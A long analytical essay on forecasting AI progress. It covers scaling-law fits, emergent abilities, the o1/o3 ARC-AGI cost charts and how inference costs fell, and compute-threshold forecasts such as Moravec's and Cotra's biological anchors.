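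The floor also changes the million-fold calculation. In the corrected fit, E is about 1.82, so no amount of compute can halve a loss of 3. But the distance from the floor shrinks as compute to the power of −0.18, so halving that distance takes only about 50 times the compute. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) surveys the literature and finds that nearly all studies get an exponent of about 0.05 when they fit a power law without a floor. That exponent therefore depends on the curve researchers chose as well as on the models. Ord noticed that the line in Hoffmann and colleagues' chart bends, and took this to mean that returns are even worse than a power law. He is right if loss is measured from zero, but returns are far better than his calculation suggests if it is measured from the floor.

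### What a small fall in loss is worth

Chinchilla also suggests that a small drop in loss may be enough for a large gain on a benchmark. The corrected formula gives a loss of 2.00 for Gopher's size and data and 1.97 for Chinchilla's. The difference is little more than 1%, but Chinchilla scored 7.6 percentage points higher on MMLU. (Chinchilla also used a better training algorithm, so the formula may not capture the whole difference between the models.) Kaplan and colleagues had earlier suggested that even a small step towards the loss floor might significantly improve quality.

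Ord concedes that the practical value of AI may scale much better than the loss does. In Tremlett and Ord's *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (2026), a reader pressed him on this, citing two OpenAI charts on which compute and revenue had both roughly tripled each year. If value grows as fast as cost, the poor returns on the scaling charts hardly matter. Ord replied that for compute to cause this revenue growth, the exponent linking them would have to stay close to 1 through several changes in how companies train and use their models. He thought it more likely that growing revenue paid for the compute, but two years of parallel growth is too little evidence to show which caused the other.

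His forecast in the same thread is more modest than the essay's title suggests. He takes no position on whether the scaling laws will continue to hold. He expects scaling to matter perhaps half as much to AI progress as it has since 2020, with an appreciable slowdown starting in 2027 rather than 2026.

### The best case for extending the line

In its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI reports that it predicted GPT-4's final loss with high accuracy by extrapolating from smaller models. It fitted a power law with a floor to models that had used at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. OpenAI measured the loss on its own computer code, which it had kept out of the training data. It made the prediction shortly after GPT-4's training run started, without using any partial results.

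This is much stronger evidence than a good fit to past data, because the line was extended four orders of magnitude to predict a result that did not yet exist. But the evidence comes from the developer, which did not publish the fitted parameters, and the conditions were unusually favourable. OpenAI trained the small models with the same method as the large one and had designed its training system to make results predictable. It also knew how much compute it would use, when and how. A forecaster who extends a trend in time has to guess when someone will buy the compute and how they will use it.

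### Abilities that seem to appear suddenly

The prediction was about loss, which few people care about for its own sake. Kaplan and colleagues had warned that the smooth decline in loss might hide abrupt changes in what models can do. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) gathered dozens of apparent cases. It calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models.

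Their evidence consists mainly of charts that plot test scores against training compute, with compute on a log scale. On a test of arithmetic with two- and three-digit numbers, versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero over several orders of magnitude of compute, then did much better at 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Google's LaMDA showed a similar jump at 10^23 FLOP. On MMLU, models trained with about 10^22 FLOP or less did no better than guessing, while those trained with 3 to 5 × 10^23 FLOP did far better.

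One of their examples shows why sceptics should not assume that a flat curve marks a permanent limit. In the Word in Context test, a model has to decide whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance when given one worked example, and its developers suggested that the model's design or training objective might be to blame. Google's PaLM later did well with a broadly similar design and about eight times as much compute.

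*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) offered a simpler explanation for many of the jumps. Many tests give credit only if the whole answer is right. Suppose an answer has k tokens and a model gets each one right with probability p, independently of the others. The probability that the whole answer is right is then p^k, which can stay near zero for a long time while p improves steadily.

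In the following invented example, each tenfold increase in compute halves the error rate per token.

| Compute | Right per token (p) | 5-token answer (p^5) | 20-token answer (p^20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 3% | 0.0001% |
| 10 | 75% | 24% | 0.3% |
| 100 | 87.5% | 51% | 7% |
| 1,000 | 93.8% | 72% | 28% |
| 10,000 | 96.9% | 85% | 53% |
| 100,000 | 98.4% | 92% | 73% |

The middle columns rise from the start. In the last column, the first two models would probably score zero on a test of a hundred questions, so the ability would seem to appear somewhere between 10 and 100 units of compute, although nothing special happens to the model there. A forecaster who measured p could have seen the rise coming, but whole-answer scores alone would have given them nothing to extrapolate. Metrics that only record a pass above some threshold have an even stronger effect. The textbook *From Approximation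 to Emergence* (2026) shows this with a score that rises in proportion to the logarithm of scale, a gentle rise that becomes a vertical step when a pass mark is applied.

Wei and colleagues had already written that all-or-nothing scoring might disguise gradual gains. For six of the tasks, they showed that the loss on the correct answer fell even among small models whose scores were flat. They did not think this fully explained the jumps, because jumps also occurred on tests where the model only had to choose among given answers.

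The economist Gary Smith blamed the horizontal axis instead. In Mind Matters' *A Graph Can Tell a Story*, he supposes that a model's accuracy follows the formula

y = 25 + 0.3x

where x is the number of parameters, in billions. Each extra billion adds 0.3 percentage points, and on ordinary axes the graph is a straight line. On a log-x chart, the points for 0.1, 1 and 10 billion parameters lie at 25.03%, 25.3% and 28%, which looks almost flat. Those for 100 and 200 billion are at 55% and 85%. The curve seems to take off although the gain per parameter never changes. The reason is that a steady step to the right on a logarithmic axis multiplies x, so any rising straight line turns into an exponential curve.

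Readers objected that this line passes 100% at 250 billion parameters. In Mind Matters' *An Illusion of Emergence, Part 2*, Smith replaced it with a curve that levels off below 100%. Each added parameter helps less than the one before, but on a chart with a logarithmic x-axis the curve still seems to shoot up after 10 billion parameters.

Smith concludes that small models would predict the large ones perfectly, but this is true only if the measurements have no error. In his first example, the models with 0.1 and 1 billion parameters differ by 0.27 points. If a test got that difference wrong by one point, the forecast for 100 billion parameters would be wrong by more than 100 points. He does not claim that real models follow either formula. His demonstration shows that the shape of a log-x chart alone can't establish a threshold, but it doesn't help anyone forecast from the flat part of the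 chart.

### How much of the jump the metric explains

Schaeffer put the claim strongly in an interview with Stanford's institute for human-centred AI: "The mirage of emergent abilities only exists because of the programmers' choice of metric". The paper's argument is less absolute. As *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) points out, Schaeffer and colleagues do not say that researchers should stop using all-or-nothing metrics. Those metrics are right for many purposes. A sum with one wrong digit is wrong, and a program with one wrong token may not run. If a harm or benefit depends on complete success, it can still arrive quickly, even if a better measurement would have made it predictable.

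Other researchers have found jumps that remain after a change of metric. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tested models saved at different stages of training on MMLU and on C-Eval, a similar exam in Chinese. Besides accuracy, it used two continuous measures: the probability that the model gave to the right choice, and the Brier score, which is the squared error of all its probabilities. All three stayed flat until the training loss fell below a certain level, and then improved. This is evidence against the claim that the metric creates the jump. Forecasters can still make some use of the pattern because developers can predict loss, but nobody knows the loss at which a new ability will appear until some model has passed it.

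*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) trained small models to add numbers, repeating the training with different random starting points. The results fell into two groups, one good and one bad, with few in between. This split appeared even under a continuous measure, the largest loss on any single token of the answer. An average over many runs can rise gradually with scale while each individual run either has the skill or lacks it. A company that can afford only one very large run would see either a jump in performance or no improvement.

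*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) offers weaker support. It reports that several continuous statistics, including word length and vocabulary, changed suddenly at the same point in training, although the loss curve showed no sign of this. But these changes occurred during the training of a small model, so they are weak evidence about whether a larger model will suddenly gain an ability that a smaller one lacked. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) concludes that the choice of metric explains some reported jumps and not others, which seems the fairest reading of the evidence.

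### Predicting test scores

Even where abilities improve smoothly, a forecaster still has to predict test scores from loss. Earlier work had suggested that scores, suitably transformed, follow a straight line as loss falls. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined existing data and found a close fit to such a line in only 39% of cases. Seemingly harmless changes to the experiment could also completely alter the trend.

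A task in the other 61% may still follow a different curve, and later work has looked for one. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) argues that no simple family of curves fits all tasks, because scores on some tasks rise steadily while others level off or get worse with scale. In its tests on 66 tasks, a neural network trained to continue a model's past scores had an average error of 1.99 percentage points, against 3.56 for logistic curves. The logistic curves were therefore also fairly close on average, although an average can hide large errors on a few tasks.

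*Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) is more optimistic about simple formulas. It predicts scores directly from training compute, without using loss. If the number of training tokens per parameter stays fixed, the logarithm of accuracy follows a power law. According to the overview *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), keeping the training data the same also helps, because loss then corresponds closely to ability even if the model's size and design change.

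These conditions explain much of the disagreement. A developer can hold the data and the tokens per parameter fixed for its next model, and a fitted curve should then predict that model fairly well. Different companies train on different data, so two of their models may have equal loss but differ in ability. There is then no particular reason to expect a curve through both to hold for the next model.

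Forecasting is still hardest when every small model scores near zero, as in the first rows of the 20-token column above. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026) addresses this by giving the models hints. With enough help, models that fail the original test answer some questions, and their accuracy rises smoothly with the amount of help. The method fits one formula relating accuracy to both compute and the level of hints, then sets the hints to zero to predict how a larger model will do unaided. In the paper's comparison, a curve fitted only to the scores without hints overestimated the larger model's score. The method requires testing a series of smaller models, so it is most useful to the developers who train them.

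## OpenAI's o1 and o3 charts: accuracy against the logarithm of cost

Developers can also improve a model's answers by increasing inference compute, the compute a trained model uses to answer a question. The chart that drew attention to this approach appeared in *Learning to reason with LLMs* (September 2024), OpenAI's announcement of o1, a model trained to write out a long chain of reasoning before it answers.

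Both panels of the chart plot o1's accuracy on AIME, a fifteen-question exam for strong American high-school mathematicians. The horizontal axis shows training compute in one panel and inference compute in the other, both on a log scale. The dots rise steadily, and the caption describes the improvement as smooth.

Neither compute axis has numbers, so a reader cannot work out how much compute the gains required. The same line could represent a gain of 20 points per tenfold increase in compute, or only 10. It is also unclear what the training axis measures. Epoch AI thinks it can only be the compute for the reasoning stage of training, because otherwise OpenAI would have had to train many versions of o1 with the earlier stage far from finished. If the reasoning stage used a small share of total training compute, a tenfold increase along the axis added little to the total.

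OpenAI does give numbers for one way of using more inference compute, having the model answer each question many times. With a single answer per question, o1 scored 74% on AIME. Taking the most common of 64 answers raised this to 83%, and using a trained scoring function to choose among 1,000 raised it to 93%. Relative to a single answer, these are gains of five or six points for each tenfold increase in the number of answers. The slope depends on the test as well as the model. On GPQA Diamond, a test of expert-level science, using 64 answers instead of one raised the score only from 77.3% to 78.0%.

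### Why repeated attempts give a straight line

In an essay on log-x charts (Forethought, January 2025), Toby Ord argues that many people were excited about o1 and its successor o3 because they had misread the charts. A straight line on these charts means that cost rises exponentially as accuracy improves. Ord calls this the signature of brute force, in which someone tries the most basic method over and over, though he adds that refined methods sometimes have exponential costs too.

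For comparison, Ord uses *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), in which Bradley Brown and colleagues tested brute force by running models up to thousands of times on each problem and keeping the best answer. This is practical when answers are easy to check. On five benchmarks of mathematics and programming, the share of problems solved typically rose in a nearly straight line from about 20% to about 80% when plotted against the logarithm of the number of attempts. OpenAI's line for o1 looks much the same, so its shape is no evidence that longer reasoning works better than repeated attempts. Ord guessed that o1 was better than brute force, but his only reason was that it had taken so long to develop.

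A simple model shows how such a line can arise. If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^n

Suppose the problems in a benchmark have values of p spread evenly, on a log scale, from 1 in 10 to 1 in 100,000. The share solved at least once is then 9% after 10 attempts at each problem, 31% after 100, 56% after 1,000, 80% after 10,000 and 98% after 100,000. Between 10 and 10,000 attempts, each tenfold increase adds 22 to 25 points because the next-hardest group of problems becomes likely to be solved, even though the model itself hasn't improved.

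ARC Prize, the nonprofit that runs the ARC-AGI puzzle benchmark, also noticed the resemblance. Its post on o1 compares OpenAI's chart with the work of Ryan Greenblatt, who scored 43% by having GPT-4o, an earlier OpenAI model, write 2,048 candidate programs for each puzzle. Without such methods, GPT-4o scored 5%.

### The o3 results on ARC-AGI-1

Each puzzle in ARC-AGI-1, the first version of the benchmark, shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to infer the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Two people who tried the private puzzles scored 97% and 98%, according to Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026), in *ARC Prize 2025*, the organisation's technical report. In December 2024 ARC Prize tested a preview of o3 on 100 unpublished puzzles at two levels of compute. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub*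 (2024) gives the results:

| Setting | Attempts per puzzle | Tokens per puzzle | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower compute | 6 | 335,000 | 75.7% |
| Higher compute | 1,024 | 57 million | 87.5% |

The higher setting used about 170 times as much compute for 12 more points, again about five points for each factor of ten.

ARC Prize plotted these scores against cost per puzzle on a logarithmic axis, together with several versions of o1 that scored between 8% and 32%. Ord points out that nobody had tested o1 and o3 at the same cost, yet many readers concluded from the chart that o3 was much better. Even the lower o3 setting used more than ten times as much compute as o1's low setting, and the higher one used more than a thousand times as much, but these gaps look modest on a log axis. The o3 points were also labeled "tuned", because OpenAI had trained o3 on 75% of the benchmark's public training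 puzzles, which it had not done with o1. When Ord connected each model's points, o3's line seemed better than o1's, but he considered this weak evidence.

The forum post *Implications of the inference scaling paradigm for AI safety* is less cautious, saying that o3 continues o1's trend and citing record scores in programming, mathematics, science and ARC-AGI. None of these scores is on OpenAI's o1 chart, which covers only AIME and lacks the scale needed to place a new model on it.

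Later tests suggest that o3 was an improvement over o1. The version OpenAI released in April 2025 had less compute available and no direct training on ARC-AGI. In ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025), it scored 41% at its low setting and 53% at medium, while typical reasoning models scored around 30%. So neither the tuning nor the thousand-fold repetition can explain all of its lead. They may well explain part of the drop from 76% to 53%, but OpenAI had also adapted the released model for chat, and outsiders cannot separate these causes.

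At the high setting, the released o3 returned answers to 37 of the 100 puzzles and got 82% of those right. ARC Prize left this result off its leaderboard because the model tended to finish the easier puzzles first. Counting the missing answers as wrong gives a score of 30%, lower than at either cheaper setting.

### A five-year forecast and what happened

Ord also used the o3 chart to make a forecast. The higher setting seemed to cost about $3,000 a puzzle, while an untrained person could solve one for about $3. (ARC Prize puts the human cost at roughly $5.) From Epoch AI he took estimates that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result about threefold each year, and that compute itself became 1.4 times cheaper. Together these cut costs about fourfold a year, so a thousandfold reduction would take

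log 1,000 / log 4 ≈ 5 years

On this view, o3 previewed what AI systems should achieve at an ordinary price after five years of progress, and crediting OpenAI with that much progress in three months was a mistake. Ord warned that rates measured for training might not apply to inference. His best guess was that AI systems would beat o3's 88% at human-level cost in less than six years. ARC Prize had been more optimistic, advising readers to plan for competition with human workers "within a fairly short timeline".

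The cost fell much faster than fourfold a year. In November 2025 Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think Preview matched o3's score at a presumed $44.26 a puzzle, according to a forum comment, *Addendum to ARC-AGI analysis (18 Nov ’25)* (2025). A month later OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.2* (2025) announced that GPT-5.2 Pro had passed 90% at about 1/390 of the o3 preview's cost. ARC Prize then verified that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, whose preview version Artificial Analysis (2026) tested in February 2026, scored 98% at $0.52 a puzzle. The last column uses ARC Prize's current estimate of o3's cost.

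| Date | System | Score | Cost per puzzle | Reduction since o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | o3 preview, higher compute | 87.5% | $4,560 | |
| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Deep Think Preview | 87.5% | $44.26 (presumed) | 103× |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 90.5% | $11.64 | 390× |
| February 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98% | $0.52 | 8,800× |

Ord's guess of less than six years was literally correct, but he had calculated a date of about 2030, and the milestone came thirteen months after his essay. If costs had fallen fourfold a year from $3,000, they would have been about $600 in February 2026, more than a thousand times what Gemini 3.1 Pro cost. The result doesn't depend on one company, since Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, from the same month, scored 93% at $1.88.

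The token counts explain much of the error. The o3 preview wrote about 56,000 tokens per attempt, and the higher setting made 1,024 attempts. GPT-5.2 Pro's output tokens cost $168 per million, so $11.64 buys at most 69,000 of them, slightly more than o3 used in one attempt. Nearly all of o3's cost came from repetition, which a more reliable model could avoid. Ord applied an average rate of algorithmic improvement to an unusually wasteful configuration.

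There was a hint of this in the log-x chart. If a model's score follows y = a + b·log₁₀ x, where x is cost, then a model that scores d points higher at every cost can reach the old score for 1/10^(d/b) of the cost. The two o3 results imply that b is about 5.3 points per tenfold increase in cost, so a 12-point improvement would cut the cost of a given score by a factor of about 180. When the line is flat, raising a given model's score is therefore very expensive, but a modestly better model can reach the same score for far less.

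### How much came from practice on the benchmark

A model may also become cheaper to run on ARC-AGI because its training included many similar puzzles. ARC Prize uses private puzzles for its official scores so that a model cannot memorise the answers, but Chollet and colleagues argue that this protection has weakened. If the private puzzles closely resemble the public ones, a reasoning model trained on many public puzzles has an advantage on the private ones.

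Chollet and colleagues think this is now happening, "accidentally or intentionally", on both ARC-AGI-1 and its harder successor ARC-AGI-2. Their evidence comes from Gemini 3 Deep Think. ARC Prize gave it the grids as numbers, without mentioning ARC-AGI or colours, but its reasoning matched numbers to the colours ARC-AGI uses for them. This strongly suggests that ARC data was well represented in its training, although they say they cannot measure how much it helped.

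Specialisation could greatly reduce costs. Chollet and colleagues describe a network built for puzzles of this kind that scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1 with only 7 million parameters. But the o3 preview had also trained on ARC-AGI puzzles, so tuning can explain the fall in cost since then only to the extent that later models trained more on such puzzles or gained more from that training.

The fall in the cost of solving ARC-AGI-1 puzzles is well established, but it would be risky to assume that reasoning in general became cheaper at the same rate. Scores on the other versions of the benchmark do not settle that question. On ARC-AGI-2, the released o3 scored below 3% in April 2025, GPT-5.2 Pro reached 54% that December, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 reached 90% in July 2026. Newer models can therefore solve more than the old puzzles, but the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles have the same format as the old ones.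 ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that the same model scored 97.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3, which puts the solver in an unfamiliar interactive environment. The ARC-AGI-3 score was a record at the time. The gap could mean that ARC-AGI-3 is harder, that developers had not yet trained for it, or both.

### How fast a fixed ability gets cheaper

Even for ARC-AGI-1, the rate depends on a starting price that ARC Prize has revised twice, although the test results and the number of tokens did not change. OpenAI never sold the o3 preview, so ARC Prize had to estimate its cost from the prices of other models. Willison (2024), in *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB*, noted that ARC Prize's first table put the lower setting at $6,677 for the benchmark's 400 public puzzles, or about $17 each, and gave no cost for the higher setting. In March 2025 ARC Prize switched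 to the price of o1-pro. Ord (2025) reported that this raised the estimate for the lower setting from $20 to $200 a puzzle, and presumably raised the estimate for the higher setting from $3,000 to $30,000. He added that people had assured him the price would soon come down. In December 2025 ARC Prize switched to the price of o3-pro, which gives $26 a puzzle for the lower setting and $4,560 for the higher.

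OpenAI announced its 390-fold reduction the next day. Starting from Ord's figure of $3,000, the reduction would have been 260-fold, and from $30,000, 2,600-fold. At Ord's fourfold yearly decline, a tenfold change in the starting cost moves the forecast date by 1.7 years.

The choice of time window changes the estimated rate even more. From the o3 preview to Gemini 3 Deep Think Preview, the cost fell about 100-fold in eleven months. From GPT-5.2 Pro to Gemini 3.1 Pro, it fell 22-fold in about two months, which would compound to more than a hundred million-fold over a year. That rate is implausible as a forecast. The same calculation gives more believable rates when the endpoints are further apart, but those rates are just as sensitive to the choice of endpoints.

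Choosing a different period can even make a falling cost trend look like a rising one. ARC Prize describes Claude Opus 5's results as competitive with those of earlier leaders "though at slightly higher cost", so a comparison with those leaders alone would suggest that top scores had become more expensive. But a more expensive new model does not raise the lowest price of the old score, as long as the earlier model is still on sale. A forecast should therefore specify whether it concerns the newest model or the cheapest one that reaches a given score.

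The trend also depends on whether a chart shows the price per token or per puzzle. GPT-5.2 cost 40% more per token than GPT-5.1, but OpenAI said that on several tests it achieved a given quality for less because it used fewer tokens. GPT-5.2 Pro's output tokens cost $168 per million, about twice the $80 that ARC Prize now assumes for o3, yet the cost per puzzle fell 390-fold from the o3 preview. A chart of token prices would show a rise over the year in which solving these puzzles became hundreds of times cheaper.

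Cheap tokens can also add up to an expensive answer if a model uses many of them. Chollet and colleagues describe an ARC-AGI-1 puzzle on which Gemini 3 Pro used 96 reasoning tokens and Gemini 3 Deep Think used 138,000. The cost per completed task, including failed attempts, is the relevant figure for predicting when AI will undercut a human worker.

### What a fair log-x chart would include

A logarithmic cost axis makes sense for data like these. In November 2025 xAI's Grok 4 Fast scored 48.5% on ARC-AGI-1 for about three cents a puzzle, and a linear axis long enough to include the o3 preview would squeeze every cheap model against the left edge. Exponentially rising costs are also sometimes worth paying. Spending $4,560 on a puzzle that a person solves for $5 is pointless, but spending that much on an important unsolved problem might be worthwhile.

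Ord recommends plotting more data on the same axes. Developers should test the old and new models over cost ranges that at least overlap, so that readers can compare their scores at equal cost. They should also add a line for repeated sampling, to show whether the new method beats brute force, and a line for people given the same budget.

These lines let a reader distinguish several kinds of improvement. A curve that shifts left reaches the same scores at a cost lower by some factor, which Ord does not usually consider great progress when costs are exponential. He is more impressed by a curve that levels off at a higher score or climbs more steeply. His example of a steeper curve is alpha-beta pruning, which lets game-playing programs skip moves that cannot affect their choice. It halves the exponent in the amount of computation needed, and so doubles the slope on a log-x chart. His model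 for a good chart is one by METR researchers that plots scores on machine-learning research tasks against the time allowed. The line for human experts climbs more steeply than those for the AI models of 2024, so people made better use of extra time.

ARC Prize's charts now meet some of these demands. In June 2025 ARC Prize tested reasoning systems from every major laboratory and plotted a Pareto frontier, the set of systems that no rival beats on both cost and accuracy. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* explains that its charts connect one model's results at different reasoning levels, and that these lines typically flatten as reasoning time increases. But the charts don't include a repeated-sampling line for each model, and they show only systems that cost less than $10,000 to run. That limit would exclude the o3 preview's score of 87.5%, which cost $456,000 for a hundred puzzles.

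## Human-level lines on compute charts: Moravec, Cotra and Aschenbrenner

A compute trend can show when a given amount of compute will be available, but not when AI will gain a particular ability. A forecast of human-level AI also needs a threshold, drawn as a horizontal line at the amount of compute such a system is thought to require. The forecast date is where the trend crosses that line.

If compute grows by g orders of magnitude a year, raising the human-level line by m orders delays the crossing by m/g years. Epoch AI's figure for leading language models is growth of 5x a year, or about 0.7 orders. Grok 4 stood at 5 × 10^26 FLOP in July 2025. If human-level AI takes 10^30 FLOP, the gap is 3.3 orders, and the trend crosses the line after 4.7 years, in spring 2030. A requirement of 10^33 FLOP would delay the crossing by another 3/0.7, or 4.3, years, to mid-2034.

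A thousandfold error in the requirement therefore shifts the forecast date by only about four years. As with Lohn and Musser's cost limits, the growth rate matters far more. At 3x a year instead of 5x, the trend reaches 10^33 in autumn 2038.

### Moravec's retina

Hans Moravec's *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998) sets the human-level line by scaling up from the retina. Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, estimated that the retina makes about 10 million detections of edges and motion a second. A robot-vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes a billion instructions a second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching the whole brain would take 10^14 instructions a second.

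Moravec checked his estimate of the brain's computing power against Deep Blue, the machine that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Deep Blue's special chips did the work of a general-purpose computer with a thirtieth of the brain's estimated power. This matched the estimate because Moravec thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply about a thirtieth of his brain's power to chess. But nobody had measured that fraction, and a different guess would have supported a different human-level line on the chart.

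Moravec plotted the computing power that $1,000 could buy, using 150 machines from 1900 to 1997. The points curve upward even on a logarithmic axis. Computer capacity doubled every two years after the Second World War, every 18 months in the 1980s and about every 12 months by the late 1990s. At the latest rate, he wrote, computers suitable for humanlike robots would appear in the 2020s.

Moravec's forecast depends heavily on his choice of a $1,000 computer. The biggest supercomputers of 1998 were already within a factor of a hundred of his human-level line, and he expected their successors to pass it within a decade. But he thought nobody would tie up a $20 million machine to do what a person can do, so he based his forecast on cheap ones. The difference between $20 million and $1,000 is 4.3 orders of magnitude, or 14 years at one doubling a year. In a commentary published with the paper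 by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (1998), the economist Robin Hanson asked whose computer was supposed to set the pace. If it was the median researcher's, he argued, the field could speed up by firing most researchers and giving supercomputers to the rest.

Moravec later described how his own forecasts had changed, in *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004):

| Time of forecast | Brain estimate (operations a second) | Machine | Expected date |
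|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 10^12 | A million linked chips, built on the scale of the Apollo programme | In about ten years |
| Mid-1980s | 10^13 | A $10,000 computer | 2020 or 2030 |
| Late 1990s | 10^14 | A $1,000 computer | About 2030 |

Between the last two rows, the requirement rose tenfold and the budget fell tenfold. Together, these changes meant that computers had to deliver 100 times as much computing per dollar, but the date hardly moved because newer data showed the cost of computing falling faster.

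The hardware half of these forecasts did well. In 2004 Virginia Tech connected 1,100 Macintosh computers for about six million dollars and passed 10^13 operations a second, Moravec's 1980s estimate of the brain's computing power. A Japanese supercomputer has since reached 10^17, a thousand times his 1998 estimate. Neither machine ran human-level AI. Moravec could answer that AI researchers had no such machines to themselves, but running a mind is also only part of the task, since someone first has to write or train it.

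### Six anchors, seventeen orders of magnitude apart

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, an analyst at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, tried to estimate the cost of training "transformative AI", meaning AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She released her work as *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020) and warned that the numbers were "very much in flux". Scott Alexander explains her method in *Biological Anchors* (2022), on his blog Astral Codex Ten.

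It starts from an estimate that the brain performs about 10^15 FLOP a second, with a plausible range of 10^13 to 10^17. Cotra added a factor of ten because human designs tend to be less efficient than biological ones. She assumed that a model of that size would have about 10^15 parameters and used scaling laws to estimate the compute needed to train it. The answer depends on how long the model must act before it can learn how well it did. Cotra called this the horizon length, which is a different thing from METR's time horizon. She also tried three routes that avoid the scaling laws or apply them to something other than the brain:

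| Anchor | Basis | Training compute (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10^15 FLOP a second over the 10^9 seconds of growing up | 10^24 | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | Feedback after minutes | 10^30 | 20% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | Feedback after hours | 10^33 | 30% |
| Genome | One parameter for each unit of information in human DNA, with a long horizon | 10^33 | 10% |
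| Neural network, long horizon | Feedback after years | 10^36 | 15% |
| Evolution | All computation by nervous systems since they first appeared | 10^41 | 10% |

The evolution figure multiplies 10^16 seconds by 10^20 animals and by 10^5 FLOP a second per animal, which in effect treats every animal as a tiny worm. The anchors' weights add up to 90%. According to Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors*, the other 10% covers the possibility that all the anchors are far too low.

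Cotra then projected three trends. Better algorithms would halve the compute requirement every two to three years. A dollar bought about 10^17 FLOP in 2020, and that price would halve every two and a half years. Spending on the largest training run would reach $1 billion in 2025 and then double every two years, up to 1% of GDP. Together with the anchors, these trends gave a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, a 50% chance by about 2050 (Alexander gives 2052) and almost 80% by 2100. Her conservative assumptions put the median at 2090 and her aggressive ones at 2040, as *Red Teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI Timelines* notes.

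Alexander was uneasy that four of the six models gave dates within twenty years of 2050 although the anchors differ so widely. He wondered whether different methods were finding the same truth. The m/g rule offers a simpler explanation. The three neural-network anchors and the genome anchor span six orders of magnitude, so at half an order a year, their dates cannot be more than about twelve years apart. They all use the same growth rates, so their agreement is no evidence that those rates are right.

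He also changed several of the model's inputs at once, and the median moved only from 2052 to 2065. But he had assumed faster algorithmic progress and given more weight to the lifetime anchor, which bring the date forward, while also assuming lower spending and a slower fall in prices, which push it back. Because these effects partly cancel, the test makes the model look less sensitive to its inputs than it is.

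### Whether the brain is any guide

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long written about AI risk, rejected the whole approach in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), an essay written as a dialogue. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that matches people across most kinds of work.) He argues that the arrival date depends on the compute available, what researchers know about building minds, and how much compute a mind takes at each level of that knowledge. Only the first appears on a chart. The brain is a single data point about how much compute evolution needed, and evolution's methods were quite unlike an engineer's.

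Yudkowsky compares computation with energy. The brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would forecast that AGI will arrive when computers can draw 20 watts, because people can see that brains and chips use energy differently. Yudkowsky thinks they use computation just as differently, and that the compute comparison seems more reasonable only because people understand less about computation. In Alexander's version of the objection, a Victorian scientist notes that the moon travels through space and concludes that ships will do so once they are as big as the moon. Even an excellent chart of the growth of ships would not support that conclusion.

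In the dialogue, an imaginary Moravec replies that his estimate is unlikely to be wrong by three orders of magnitude, and that even an error that large would be "just 10 years of Moore's Law". This applies the m/g rule with a doubling every year. Yudkowsky answers that the line itself moves down over time, because the requirement falls as knowledge accumulates. An estimate made with today's methods is therefore more likely to be too high than too low.

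The essay's argument about how fast the line falls is easier to test than the rest. If algorithms had become twice as efficient only every two or three years, the methods of 2006, given about fifty times as much compute, should have matched any AI system of 2021. Yudkowsky found this absurd, because the methods that made deep networks trainable had barely appeared in 2006.

Holden Karnofsky, who led Open Philanthropy, defended the report on his blog, Cold Takes. In *Forecasting Transformative AI*, he conceded that the method lacks the track record of climate modelling but called it the best available way to estimate a date. He also pointed out that compute will probably pass some of the report's extreme milestones this century. On this reading, the anchors give rough bounds instead of a precise date. This fairly answers the 20-watt comparison, because an upper bound doesn't require machines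 and brains to work alike. But it does little to support the 2050 median, which was the figure most people quoted.

### The slope of the line that falls

Cotra brought her median forecast forward by a decade within two years, as Stein-Perlman (2022) reported in *Ajeya's TAI timeline shortened from 2050 to 2040*. Much of the change came from lowering the line a system had to reach. She had pictured a system able to do almost any job a person can do remotely, but now thought it might be enough to automate most of the work of AI research, which would then speed up everything else. She also decided that she had underestimated, by a factor of nearly ten, how much compute a dollar bought in 2020.

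Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) looks at how the projections turned out, using a report card by John Crox based on Epoch AI's data. Cotra did well on compute. Her assumptions imply that a $1 billion training run in 2025 would buy about 4 × 10^26 FLOP, close to Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4. When she made the projection, spending $1 billion on one run seemed absurd to many readers, including Alexander.

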